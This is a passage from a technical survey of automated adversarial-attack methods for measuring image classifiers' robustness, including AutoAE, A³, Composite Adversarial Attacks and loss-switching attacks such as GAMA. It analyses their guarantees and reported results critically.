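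The proof assumes that an entry breaks the same images whatever else is in the ensemble. Liu and colleagues fix the attacks' random seeds to make this true. The assumption may not hold when each attack starts from the previous one's output, as in Composite Adversarial Attack, an earlier program that searches for good sequences of attacks.

To prove the guarantee, let $T$ be the total number of steps in the entries AutoAE chose, before the clean-up, and let $Q^*$ be the best success rate that any ensemble from the same pool can reach in $T$ steps. Let $Q_j$ be AutoAE's success rate after $j$ entries, and $t_j$ the number of steps in the $j$th entry.

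Imagine adding the whole of the best ensemble to AutoAE's first $j-1$ entries. The success rate would rise to at least $Q^*$, a gain of at least $Q^* - Q_{j-1}$ for at most $T$ steps. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of its entries separately sum to at least as much. At least one of those entries must therefore gain $(Q^* - Q_{j-1})/T$ or more per step. AutoAE chooses the entry with the highest gain per step, so

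$$Q_j - Q_{j-1} \ge \frac{t_j}{T}\,(Q^* - Q_{j-1}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q^* - Q_j \le \Big(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\Big)(Q^* - Q_{j-1}).$$

Each entry thus multiplies the remaining shortfall by at most $1 - t_j/T$. The shortfall starts at $Q^*$, and $1 - x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$, so after all $m$ entries

$$Q^* - Q_m \le Q^* \prod_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\Big) \le Q^* e^{-(t_1 + \dots + t_m)/T} = \frac{Q^*}{e}.$$

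AutoAE therefore reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate. Guaranteeing a higher fraction is NP-hard in general, as Streeter and Golovin point out for a wider class of scheduling problems in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*.

The guarantee is too loose to help much in practice, because published evaluations often differ by less than 0.1 percentage points of robust accuracy. If the best ensemble could break half of the sample images, AutoAE might break only 31.6% of them, giving a robust accuracy on the sample of 68.4% instead of 50%.

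### Which step budgets the proof covers

The proof establishes the guarantee only at step counts where an entry finishes, although Liu and colleagues present it as holding at any number of steps up to $T$. The last line of the proof requires the steps of the chosen entries to add up to exactly the budget, a condition that Streeter and Golovin include when they state the result.

In the worked example, suppose an attack breaks nothing if it stops early. After 100 steps, C has finished and B still has 25 steps to go, so the ensemble has broken two images. Running B alone would have broken five, so AutoAE has reached only 40% of the best possible result at that point.

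The same thing happens if the evaluator sets the limit at 100 steps. AutoAE picks C, which leaves too few steps for B, so it returns C alone. The theorem still holds because it compares C only with other ensembles of 25 steps.

The loss can be much worse. Suppose one attack breaks a single image in one step and another breaks 99 other images in 100 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, AutoAE takes the first attack because its gain per step is slightly higher, and then has no room for the second. This is why, as Feldman and Nutov (2020) explain in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, choosing by gain per step guarantees no constant fraction of the optimum under a fixed limit, even if the algorithm goes on to try other attacks that still fit. They also analyse repairs. Comparing the final result with the best single attack and keeping the better of the two guarantees at least 42.7% of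 the optimum. Trying every pair of attacks as a starting point and completing each greedily restores the full 63%.

For a pool as small as the one Liu and colleagues used, an evaluator could avoid the problem by checking every possible ensemble against the stored results. Their $\ell_\infty$ pool has five attacks with eight possible step counts each, so if each attack appears at most once, there are only $9^5$, or 59,049, ensembles.

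None of this matters if AutoAE stops because the ensemble already breaks every sample image that the pool can break.

### The bound on the average number of steps

A second guarantee is that, without a step limit, AutoAE's average number of steps before an image breaks is at most four times the lowest possible. In the example, C followed by B breaks two images after 25 steps and five after 125, an average of 96 steps. A followed by B would take longer in total but average 93, because it breaks four images after 50 steps.

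Liu and colleagues leave out the proof, but Streeter and Golovin give one. Suppose a share $R$ of the images is still unbroken and the best available entry breaks a share $s$ per step. Diminishing returns imply that no schedule, even one started from scratch, can leave less than $R/2$ unbroken within $R/(2s)$ steps. Streeter and Golovin draw each schedule's average as an area on a chart. They show that the greedy schedule's shape, shrunk to half its height and half its width, fits inside the best schedule's area. The greedy schedule's average is therefore at most four times the best schedule's.

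The bound is informative only if the averages exclude images that no attack in the pool can break. Such an image has an infinite waiting time under any schedule, so including even one makes both averages infinite.

Both guarantees also depend on the pool, the model and the sample images. If every attack in the pool fails on the same images, the best ensemble from that pool will fail on them too. Liu and colleagues intended ensembles that AutoAE builds for one model to be used on others, but the proofs don't cover how well they will do there.

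### From two older models to 45 defences

Liu and colleagues gave AutoAE 11 candidate attacks. Five were for $\ell_\infty$ budgets: APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB, an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, and MultiTargeted. The other six were DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which looks for small $\ell_2$ perturbations, and $\ell_2$ versions of those five. Each attack had one restart, and the total limit was 1,000 steps. The sample was 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set.

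Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for each norm, using a model from a 2019 software library. They chose models ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards to see whether ensembles built on weaker defences would also work on stronger ones.

For $\ell_\infty$, AutoAE chose APGD-CE for 32 steps, FAB for 63, APGD-DLR for 160 and MultiTargeted for 378, a total of 633. For $\ell_2$, Liu and colleagues list APGD-CE and APGD-DLR for 32 steps each, MultiTargeted for 63 and DDN for 625. This list conflicts with the rest of their paper, which describes the $\ell_2$ ensemble as having three attacks and, in the appendix, limits DDN to 504 steps.

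Both ensembles combine CE, DLR and MultiTargeted's separate loss for each wrong class, and neither includes the Carlini–Wagner attack. FAB's presence in the $\ell_\infty$ ensemble is a little surprising, since Melis and colleagues found that it added almost nothing after targeted APGD-DLR. AutoAE may have picked FAB before adding the long MultiTargeted run, and could not remove it later.

Liu and colleagues then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The table compares the results with the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench listed for each model in January 2022, whichever attack produced it.

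| Dataset and budget | Models | New lowest estimates | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 20 | 15 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 0.01 to 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 5 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

AutoAE gave a new lowest estimate of robust accuracy on 29 of the 45 models, tied the previous lowest on 14 and did slightly worse on two. Its estimate was never higher than AutoAttack's. But 22 of the 29 improvements were smaller than 0.1 percentage points. On the top CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack estimated robust accuracy at 66.58% and AutoAE at 66.53%, a difference of five images in 10,000.

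The ImageNet improvements are larger, but the tests used only 5,000 images, so the smallest improvement is a difference of nine images. The largest improvement overall, from 67.68% to 64.40%, is on an $\ell_2$ model by Rice, Wong and Kolter. It looks like an outlier, because on the other 14 $\ell_2$ models AutoAE lowered the best known figure by at most 0.04 percentage points.

AutoAE produced an even stranger result when it built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model. Liu and colleagues report that this ensemble reduced the model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, 20 points below the general ensemble's result. They take this as a sign of what AutoAE can do when it builds an ensemble against a stronger model. However, the new ensemble consists of MultiTargeted for 128 steps, APGD-CE for 160, the Carlini–Wagner attack for 250 and FAB for 126. Three of these four attacks were also in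 the general ensemble, where MultiTargeted ran for almost three times as long. It is hard to see how the remaining changes could make the model misclassify another 2,000 images. An error, such as perturbations larger than the budget, seems more likely than a real gain of this size.

The 45-model test also provides little evidence about defences that mask their gradients. AutoAE's pool contained no gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, and adding one would probably not have helped. Square Attack broke almost no further images on the robust models that Melis and colleagues tested, so AutoAE would have had no reason to choose it when building an ensemble on a similar model. The finished ensemble would then have lacked it against a defence with masked gradients. An automatic method is likely to include Square Attack only if some of the models used to build the ensemble mask their gradients.

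### Building the ensemble from several models

Scionis and colleagues use a similar greedy rule but choose the ensemble by its average performance over several models. Their pool consists of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

An ensemble's score is based on a plot of the model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. The score is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at the model's accuracy on unaltered images, divided by the same area for the whole pool with every attack run at full length. A score of 1 means that the ensemble does as well as the whole pool, and a lower score shows how much less effective the shorter evaluation is on the models used to build it.

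In each round, the algorithm can add an attack or lengthen one it has already chosen, and it divides the gain by the number of extra queries (forward or backward passes). AutoAE instead treats a short run and a later, longer run of the same attack as separate entries, so both count toward its step limit even though the clean-up removes the short one. In the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, some attacks received only 100 or 200 of the 1,000 queries allowed per attack, because longer runs rarely found smaller perturbations.

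They tested the ensembles on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they had not used to build the ensembles. With 4,000 queries per image, the $\ell_2$ ensemble scored at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. The $\ell_1$ ensemble, for which the sum of all the changes to an image is limited, did so on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The $\ell_\infty$ ensemble did so on 10. These scores cover a range of perturbation budgets, so a higher score doesn't always mean a lower robust accuracy at the single budget that RobustBench uses.

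### Dividing the steps among images

AutoAE decides how long each attack runs, but every image that survives gets the same number of steps. Many of these images will never break, and steps spent on them are wasted. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, introduced a method, A³, that gives up on the least promising images and gives the others more steps. (Ye Liu, who led this work, is not the Liu of AutoAE.)

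A³ runs PGD with the margin loss and restarts it many times. Before each restart, it sorts the unbroken images by their loss and drops those with the lowest values, which are furthest from being misclassified. The share it drops starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points per restart to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The length of each run grows from 25 steps to 50. An image that stays in for the first ten runs gets 425 steps, while one that A³ drops at the first opportunity gets 25. If no image broke, the average image would get 210 steps over those ten runs.

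Dropping low-loss images works only if the loss predicts which images will break. Ye Liu and colleagues attacked five models for 2,000 iterations and marked the images that broke, then repeated the attack and recorded how these images ranked by loss. They were in the top 60% after 100 iterations and later in the top 5%. A dropped image that would have broken later still counts as robust, so dropping images can make the robustness estimate too high but never too low.

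A³ also learns where to start. Before each run, it takes seven steps that push the logits in a chosen direction, such as lowering one class's logit and raising another's. The directions are random in the first run, and later runs favour those similar to ones that led to successful attacks on the same model. On some models, the successful starts had raised the true class's logit, the opposite of what an attacker would normally try. Ye Liu and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains this.

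With the same settings on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models, A³ gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47, by about 0.1 points on average, using roughly a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. Much of the reduction in forward passes comes from A³ having no equivalent of Square Attack. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack needed 51.2 million forward passes, about 33 million of them for Square Attack, which makes 5,000 queries for each image still classified correctly.

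A³ saved much less computation on four defences where ordinary PGD badly overestimates robustness. On one of them, adversarial interpolation training, it used about two thirds as many backward passes as AutoAttack and lowered the estimated robustness from 36.45% to 36.21%.

Ye Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each idea on four models by adding the two, one at a time, to PGD with random starting directions. Learned directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 to 0.64 points, and dropping images lowered it by a further 0.08 to 1.17 points. Both had their largest effect on Feature Scatter, another of the four difficult defences.

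Eighteen models appear in both the A³ and AutoAE papers. A³ gave the lower estimate of robust accuracy on 14, AutoAE on two, and they tied on two. The two estimates were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on 17 of the 18 models. Both methods rely on gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate.

The exception is a defence by Zhang and colleagues, for which AutoAE reports 59.18% and A³ reports 59.53%. The difference may come from the budget, because Ye Liu and colleagues ran A³ on this model at 0.031, while the AutoAE results list it under 8/255, or about 0.0314. On Engstrom2019, robust accuracy under PGD with CE fell by 22 points when the budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255. At that rate, going from 0.031 to 8/255 would lower robust accuracy by about half a point, enough to explain both the gap between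 the two methods and AutoAE's 0.46-point improvement on the leaderboard figure for this model.

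## Chaining attacks and searching for the best sequence

In AutoAttack and AutoAE, every attack starts afresh, so any progress made by a failed attack is lost. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, keep that progress by connecting the attacks in a chain. In their method, CAA, each attack starts from the image that the previous attack produced. They call a sequence of this kind an attack policy. Three attacks in a row turn an image $x$ into

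$$x' = A_3(A_2(A_1(x))).$$

The result depends on the order of the attacks and the settings of each one, so CAA includes a program that searches for a good policy.

### Staying within the budget

Each attack in a policy has its own number of steps and its own magnitude, which is the largest change it may make to the image it receives. These changes can add up to more than the overall budget. If the budget is 8/255 and a pixel value starts at 100, the first attack may raise it to 107, and a second attack with a magnitude of 8/255 could then take it to 115. CAA prevents this by re-projecting the image after each attack, which pulls back any change from the original that exceeds the overall budget. Here it would set the value to 108. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it shrinks the whole change to the allowed length. Re-projection can turn a misclassified image back into a correctly classified one, so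 an evaluator has to count successes after it.

CAA doesn't limit the combined change to an image when it chains attacks that have no norm budget, which makes some of its most striking results hard to compare with the others. Mao and colleagues introduce chaining with an example in which rotating and shifting the image, then taking one gradient step, gives a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the same two attacks. But the chained image has been both rotated and perturbed, which neither attack could do alone. The same difficulty arises with their results on two defences for telling birds from bicycles. The defences kept nearly 100% accuracy under each of the simple attacks that Mao and colleagues tried, but almost none under a policy that added fog twice and then a small perturbation. These results show that the defences fail against combined changes, but not that chaining is a better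 way to search within a fixed budget.

### Why the starting point matters

Within a fixed budget, chaining can only reduce the optimisation gap, by giving an attack a better starting point. Mao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks move the image close to the boundary between classes, where later attacks can succeed more easily. They cite *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2020), in which Suya and colleagues found that starting points near the boundary can be better than the original image. That work studied attacks that have no access to the model's gradients and must limit their queries, so it supports chaining gradient attacks only indirectly.

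The reason for chaining is clearer when the attacks use different losses. In the earlier example, the classifier's two largest logits are 140 and 20, and PGD with CE can't move. If an attack with the margin loss first brings the two logits to 60 and 50, the CE gradient is small but no longer zero, and PGD can continue from that point. More generally, one loss may still have an upward direction at a point where another has none.

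A bad starting point can also affect later attacks in a chain, because each one starts where the previous one ended. In the one-dimensional example from Gowal and colleagues, an attack with the margin loss that begins on the wrong side gets stuck at a local maximum that is not adversarial. A second attack with the same loss would stay there, but MultiTargeted could escape, and an attack with the same loss and a new random start might succeed.

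How much of the previous attack's progress is kept depends on the next attack. Mao and colleagues leave PGD's random start switched on, which moves the image away from where the previous attack stopped. They also replace fixed step sizes with an adaptive scheme based on APGD. If they kept APGD's first step of twice the budget, that step would move almost every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started. The previous attack would then influence the next one mainly through the gradient at the point where it stopped.

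### Ninety million policies

For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, CAA can choose from six attacks:

- PGD with CE
- PGD with CE and momentum
- PGD with the margin loss
- MultiTargeted
- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step
- SPSA, which estimates the gradient from pairs of queries

A seventh operation returns the image unchanged, so a policy with three places can contain fewer than three attacks. Each operation has eight possible magnitudes and eight possible step counts. The number of policies of length three is therefore

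$$(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3 = 448^3 = 89{,}915{,}392.$$

This count includes duplicates, because FGSM always takes one step and the operation that does nothing has no settings. Without the duplicates, each place has 329 choices, which gives about 36 million policies. Mao and colleagues needed eight hours to test 100 random policies, so testing all 36 million at that speed would take more than 300 years.

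AutoAE's shortcut of looking up stored results doesn't work for chains, because the images an attack breaks may depend on which attacks ran before it. CAA also has no equivalent of AutoAE's 63% guarantee.

### The genetic algorithm

CAA searches with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002 for problems with more than one aim. CAA's aims are low robust accuracy and few gradient evaluations. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

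The search begins with 20 random policies. In each of 40 generations, the algorithm produces 10 new ones by crossover, which joins part of one policy to part of another, and mutation, which randomly changes an attack or one of its settings. It then pools the old and new policies and keeps those that no other policy dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. If there isn't room for a whole group, the algorithm keeps the policies in it that differ most from their neighbours.

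Suppose there is room for three of these five policies.

| Policy | Robust accuracy | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| P | 52.0% | 100 |
| Q | 51.8% | 150 |
| R | 51.0% | 500 |
| S | 50.0% | 400 |
| T | 49.0% | 800 |

S dominates R, and none of the other four dominates another. P and T are the extremes, so the algorithm keeps both. For Q and S it computes a crowding distance, which adds up the gaps between a policy's two neighbours on each aim, as a share of the full range:

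$$d_Q = \frac{52.0 - 50.0}{3.0} + \frac{400 - 100}{700} \approx 1.10, \qquad d_S = \frac{51.8 - 49.0}{3.0} + \frac{800 - 150}{700} \approx 1.86.$$

S has the larger distance and takes the last place. Q is nearly the same as P, so losing it costs little variety.

At the end there may still be several policies that none of the others dominates. To choose one, Mao and colleagues combine the two aims in a single score and take the policy with the lowest value:

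$$\mathcal{L} = -(\text{number of images broken}) + \alpha \times (\text{total steps}).$$

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and searched on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. As printed, the formula gives 1,000 extra steps the same weight as one broken image, or 0.025 percentage points of robust accuracy. The step count would then matter only when choosing between policies that were almost equally strong.

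### How well the search works

Mao and colleagues compared NSGA-II with three other search methods. In their reinforcement learning method, a small neural network generates policies and is trained on their scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a model that predicts a policy's score and uses it to choose the next policy to test. The table shows the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under the best policy from each search. Under AutoAttack, this model's robust accuracy is 49.25%, the same as Engstrom2019's.

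| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random policies | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

NSGA-II did better than reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation in less time. Its lead over random search is less informative, because NSGA-II tested about 420 policies and random search tested 100. The random result is also surprisingly poor. MultiTargeted alone, at full magnitude and with 100 steps, reduced accuracy to 50.12%. A random policy of length three has about a 5% chance of including MultiTargeted at full magnitude, so the chance that none of 100 random policies includes it is below 1%, and at least one should have reduced accuracy to close to 50%.

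*A3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) provides a second comparison. It is a software platform, unrelated to A³, that searches for attacks and for robust network designs. Its policies have up to three attacks of at most 50 steps each, and the search can choose the loss for most attacks. Sun and colleagues searched on one adversarially trained model and tested the resulting policies on others. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, NSGA-II's policy gave a lower robust accuracy than random search's on five defences and a higher one on two. On ImageNet, it gave a lower robust accuracy on five of six defences and tied on the other, where both policies reduced robust accuracy to zero. But the CIFAR-10 search took 0.97 GPU-days for NSGA-II and 0.06 for random search, so the comparison doesn't show what random search would have found in the same time.

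The platform's results also suggest that finding the right attack matters more than the search method. Neither NSGA-II nor random search included MultiTargeted in its $\ell_\infty$ policy. Differential evolution, an evolutionary method like NSGA-II, did include it, after a search that took only 0.15 GPU-days and ignored running time. On adversarial interpolation training, its policy reduced accuracy to 36.6%, compared with 65.8% for NSGA-II and 68.4% for random search. Its policy took about four times as long as NSGA-II's on that defence, but running time is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because 50-step attacks without MultiTargeted took half as long as NSGA-II's policy and still left accuracy at 62% or higher.

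A second 2022 paper by Sun, Yao and colleagues, *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, criticized CAA's search for starting from a random population. With eight equally likely magnitudes, two thirds of random three-attack policies contain no attack at full magnitude. Their own search starts with every attack at full magnitude. They also rebuilt CAA's search, because its code was not public, and ran it separately on each target model. In 8 of 13 CIFAR-10 tests, the policy it found was weaker than the one Mao and colleagues had published for general use. On adversarial interpolation training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the rebuilt search's policy left 44.0% accuracy, compared with 36.4% for the published policy. The rebuilt search may differ from the original, but a genetic algorithm can evidently produce a policy several points weaker than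 a good one.

### Chain or ensemble?

The best $\ell_\infty$ policy Mao and colleagues found in their search was MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted for another 25, and then PGD with the margin loss for 125, all at the full perturbation limit of 8/255. MultiTargeted runs separately for each of nine wrong classes, so the policy uses $9 \times 50 + 9 \times 25 + 125 = 800$ gradient evaluations per image. Mao and colleagues describe the last attack as a margin-based complement to attacks based on cross-entropy. But by their own definition, MultiTargeted also maximises differences between logits, so the three attacks are more alike than that description suggests.

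They compared this chain with the best single attack, MultiTargeted, and with an ensemble that their search built from MultiTargeted, PGD with CE and PGD with the margin loss. MultiTargeted used 900 gradient evaluations and the ensemble used 800. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on seven CIFAR-10 defences. The last column shows the results when they searched for a new chain on each defence.

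| Defence | Single attack | Ensemble | Chain found on the first model | Chain found on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.12 | 49.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| TRADES | 52.01 | 51.51 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 55.23 | 55.02 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| MMA | 41.85 | 41.56 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| JEM | 9.12 | 8.33 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| PCL | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Training with unlabelled data | 60.74 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 |

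The chain was stronger than the ensemble on all seven, by 0.20 to 0.86 points, with the same number of gradient evaluations. Mao and colleagues conclude that chaining works better than an ensemble. But CAA also keeps the output of every attack in the chain and counts an image as broken if any of those outputs is misclassified, so each chain is also an ensemble. The two methods also use different attacks, since the chain has a second MultiTargeted run where the ensemble has PGD with CE. Mao and colleagues don't report the test that would isolate the effect of chaining, which is to run the chain's three attacks once in sequence and once with each starting from the original image.

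The second paper by Sun, Yao and colleagues comes closer to it, because their search also decides how the attacks connect. A policy contains up to four attacks, and each can start from the original image or from the output of an earlier attack. The search combines NSGA-II with local search, which changes one setting at a time and keeps the best result. It optimizes for both robust accuracy and actual running time.

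The search covered eight CIFAR-10 defences with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Three of the eight winning policies were pure chains, three mixed chains and ensembles, and two were pure ensembles, such as the one for adversarial interpolation training, where every attack started from the original image. If chaining had a large and general advantage, chains should have won more often. The results can't rule out a small advantage, because the first stage of the search scored policies on only 36 images, where one image changes the score by almost three points, and the final tests used 500 images, where one image changes it by 0.2 points.

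Mao and colleagues tested CAA with chains of one, two, three, five and seven attacks and found that longer chains were stronger, though the effect was smallest for $\ell_2$ budgets. Longer chains also allow more computation, so this result doesn't separate the benefit of chaining from that of extra steps. The later attacks in the five-attack policy seem to have added little, since the policy began with the same two MultiTargeted runs as the three-attack policy and ended with one FGSM step of 1/255.

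### Is it worth searching again for each model?

In the table above, a new search on the target model lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with the policy found on the first model. The policy also transferred to other datasets and network designs. On an adversarially trained DenseNet, the new search found the same policy. On models for CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, a new search lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.17 points compared with the transferred policy. A search on CIFAR-10 took about three GPU-days, and Mao and colleagues conclude that a new search isn't always necessary, though they warn that a policy isn't guaranteed to transfer to a different kind of defence.

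Sun and colleagues found larger gains on less conventional defences with their memetic search. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, searching on the target instead of reusing a policy lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on seven of the eight defences, but from 3.6% to 1.8% on the eighth, which uses manifold regularisation. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the same defence had 27.4% accuracy under the reused policy and 23.4% or 25.8% under the new one (the paper's tables differ). AutoAttack lowered it further, to 20.6%. AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square Attack, may explain the difference, since the pool for the $\ell_2$ search contained only gradient-based attacks.

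### Objections from AutoAE's designers

Liu and colleagues, who designed AutoAE as a simpler alternative, make three objections to CAA. NSGA-II returns a set of policies, so the user has to choose one by weighting attack strength against computation, and the best weighting is hard to know. The user also has to set the policy's length. And chaining requires re-projection, which an ensemble doesn't need.

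The last objection matters little in practice, because re-projection needs no gradient evaluations. CAA does require choosing a length, but it treats that length as a maximum and can fill a place with an operation that does nothing. AutoAE similarly requires a limit on total steps. The objection about weights is stronger, because Mao and colleagues used different values of $\alpha$ for the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ searches and don't report how other values would change the winning policy.

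The better argument for AutoAE is its results. Liu and colleagues reported figures for AutoAE and CAA on 13 defences. AutoAE's estimate of robust accuracy was lower on nine, equal on three and higher on one, although CAA had searched separately for each defence while AutoAE used one fixed ensemble per norm. Building an ensemble also took about half as many GPU hours as a CAA search. The differences in robust accuracy are tiny, at most 0.09 points, and the two methods chose from different pools of attacks. Still, AutoAE got these results without any chaining, so a well-chosen ensemble can apparently make up for the lack of it.

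## Switching losses during one attack

A chain passes an image from one attack to the next. Similarly, an evaluator can change the loss partway through a single PGD run and continue from the point already reached. The switch needs no extra gradient evaluations.

### Why a change of loss can help

PGD with one loss makes most of its progress early. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), average cross-entropy rose over the first steps of a 20-step run and then levelled off. Running longer often achieves little. In *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on a training method, using 1,000 PGD steps instead of 40 lowered one model's robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%. A different loss may still make progress from the point where the first has stalled, as in a chain of attacks.

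The losses also suit different parts of a run. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the CE gradient raises the logit of every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. This lets the attack explore several directions at the start, but makes it hard to concentrate on one of them later. The margin loss has a narrower focus, which is more useful close to the decision boundary.

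*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) illustrates a stalled run with a linear classifier that has two input values and three classes. The true class has a logit of 0.105, class 2 has −0.442 and class 3 has −0.488. With the paper's $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4, no allowed change causes a mistake, but the example works with 0.6. At that budget, the logit of class 2 can get no closer than 0.09 below that of the true class, while the logit of class 3 can rise 0.12 above it. PGD with the margin loss pushes the image toward class 2, the stronger rival at the start, and gets stuck at the edge of the budget. If PGD switches to CE there, the gradient also includes class 3, and the image crosses into that class within a few steps. CE alone would also have succeeded, so the example shows only that switching to a second loss can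 make up for a bad first choice.

### Alternating between the standard losses

Antoniou and colleagues divide a run into equal stages, each with its own loss. With 100 steps and two losses, PGD might use CE for the first 50 steps and the margin loss for the last 50. They tested this under $\ell_\infty$ budgets on 25 RobustBench models, of which 15 were for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Every run started from the unaltered image and took 100 steps, with a step size of a quarter of the budget and no restarts.

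The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 models. In the "separate runs" column, the attack takes 50 steps with CE and 50 with the margin loss, starting from the original image each time, and succeeds if either run fools the model.

| Model | CE | Margin | Separate runs | CE, then margin | Margin, then CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 50.75 | 50.29 | 50.95 |
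| Carmon2019 | 62.09 | 60.86 | 60.18 | 60.00 | 60.27 |
| Hendrycks2019 | 57.38 | 56.61 | 55.52 | 55.41 | 55.62 |
| Andriushchenko2020 | 47.14 | 46.62 | 44.81 | 44.56 | 44.94 |
| Addepalli2021 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.78 | 51.45 | 51.79 |

Switching from CE to the margin loss during the attack gave a lower robust accuracy than either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the better single loss, switching lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 32.64% with either loss alone and 30.00% with switching.

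Switching losses helps only if they differ enough. Switching from the margin to the closely related DLR gave almost the same results as the margin alone. On CIFAR-10, using all three losses in turn was at most 0.09 points better than using CE and then the margin.

The separate runs provide the comparison missing for Composite Adversarial Attack, because they use the same losses and number of steps without carrying progress from one loss to the next. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, the separate runs beat the better single loss by about 0.77 points on average, and running the two losses in sequence added another 0.28. Most of the gain therefore came from using two different losses, and about a quarter came from starting the second where the first had stopped.

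Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching makes the search explore more widely. They measured the distance between successive points of a run on three models, averaged over 100 images. With one loss, the moves shortened as the run went on, but with two or three losses they lengthened abruptly at each switch. Since the step size was fixed, the moves probably shortened because more pixel values had reached the edge of the budget, where the projection cancels any further push outwards. A new loss reverses some of the gradient's signs and moves those values back inside. But a random jump would also lengthen the moves, so this measurement can't show that the new points are better.

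### GAMA: an extra term that fades

The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA, changes the loss gradually. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), define the margin on probabilities instead of logits and add a term for how far the model's output has moved:

$$L = \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \, \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

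Here $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the class probabilities for the original and changed images. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls linearly to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the remaining 75 steps use only the margin.

The gradient of the extra term is

$$2\lambda \sum_i \big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big) \nabla_x p_i(x').$$

The term's gradient weights each class in proportion to how much its probability has already changed, so it reinforces the direction in which the image is moving, somewhat like momentum. This gradient is zero at the original image, where no probability has changed yet, so GAMA starts by randomly moving every pixel value up or down by the full budget.

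In a test on the TRADES model with 100 steps and no restarts, Sriramanan and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time. Robust accuracy under PGD was 55.61% with CE, 54.19% with the usual margin and 53.94% with the margin on probabilities. Adding the fading term lowered it to 53.73%, and then adding the new starting noise lowered it to 53.29%. The noise lowered accuracy about twice as much as the fading term, which gives the attack its name. With only ten steps, where they kept $\lambda$ constant, the term didn't help.

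In the main comparison by Sriramanan and colleagues, GAMA gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD and FAB on all ten CIFAR-10 defences. However, GAMA still depends on gradients. On one MNIST model, robust accuracy was 87.27% under GAMA and 79.02% under AutoAttack, a difference they attribute to Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack.

Antoniou and colleagues regard GAMA as, in effect, a switching attack, because its extra loss term dominates the first steps and then disappears. Their three-loss schedule, using GAMA's step sizes, did better than GAMA on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, tied on two and did worse on two. Most differences were below 0.2 points. This result fits their interpretation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish it.

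### Margin decomposition: one logit at a time

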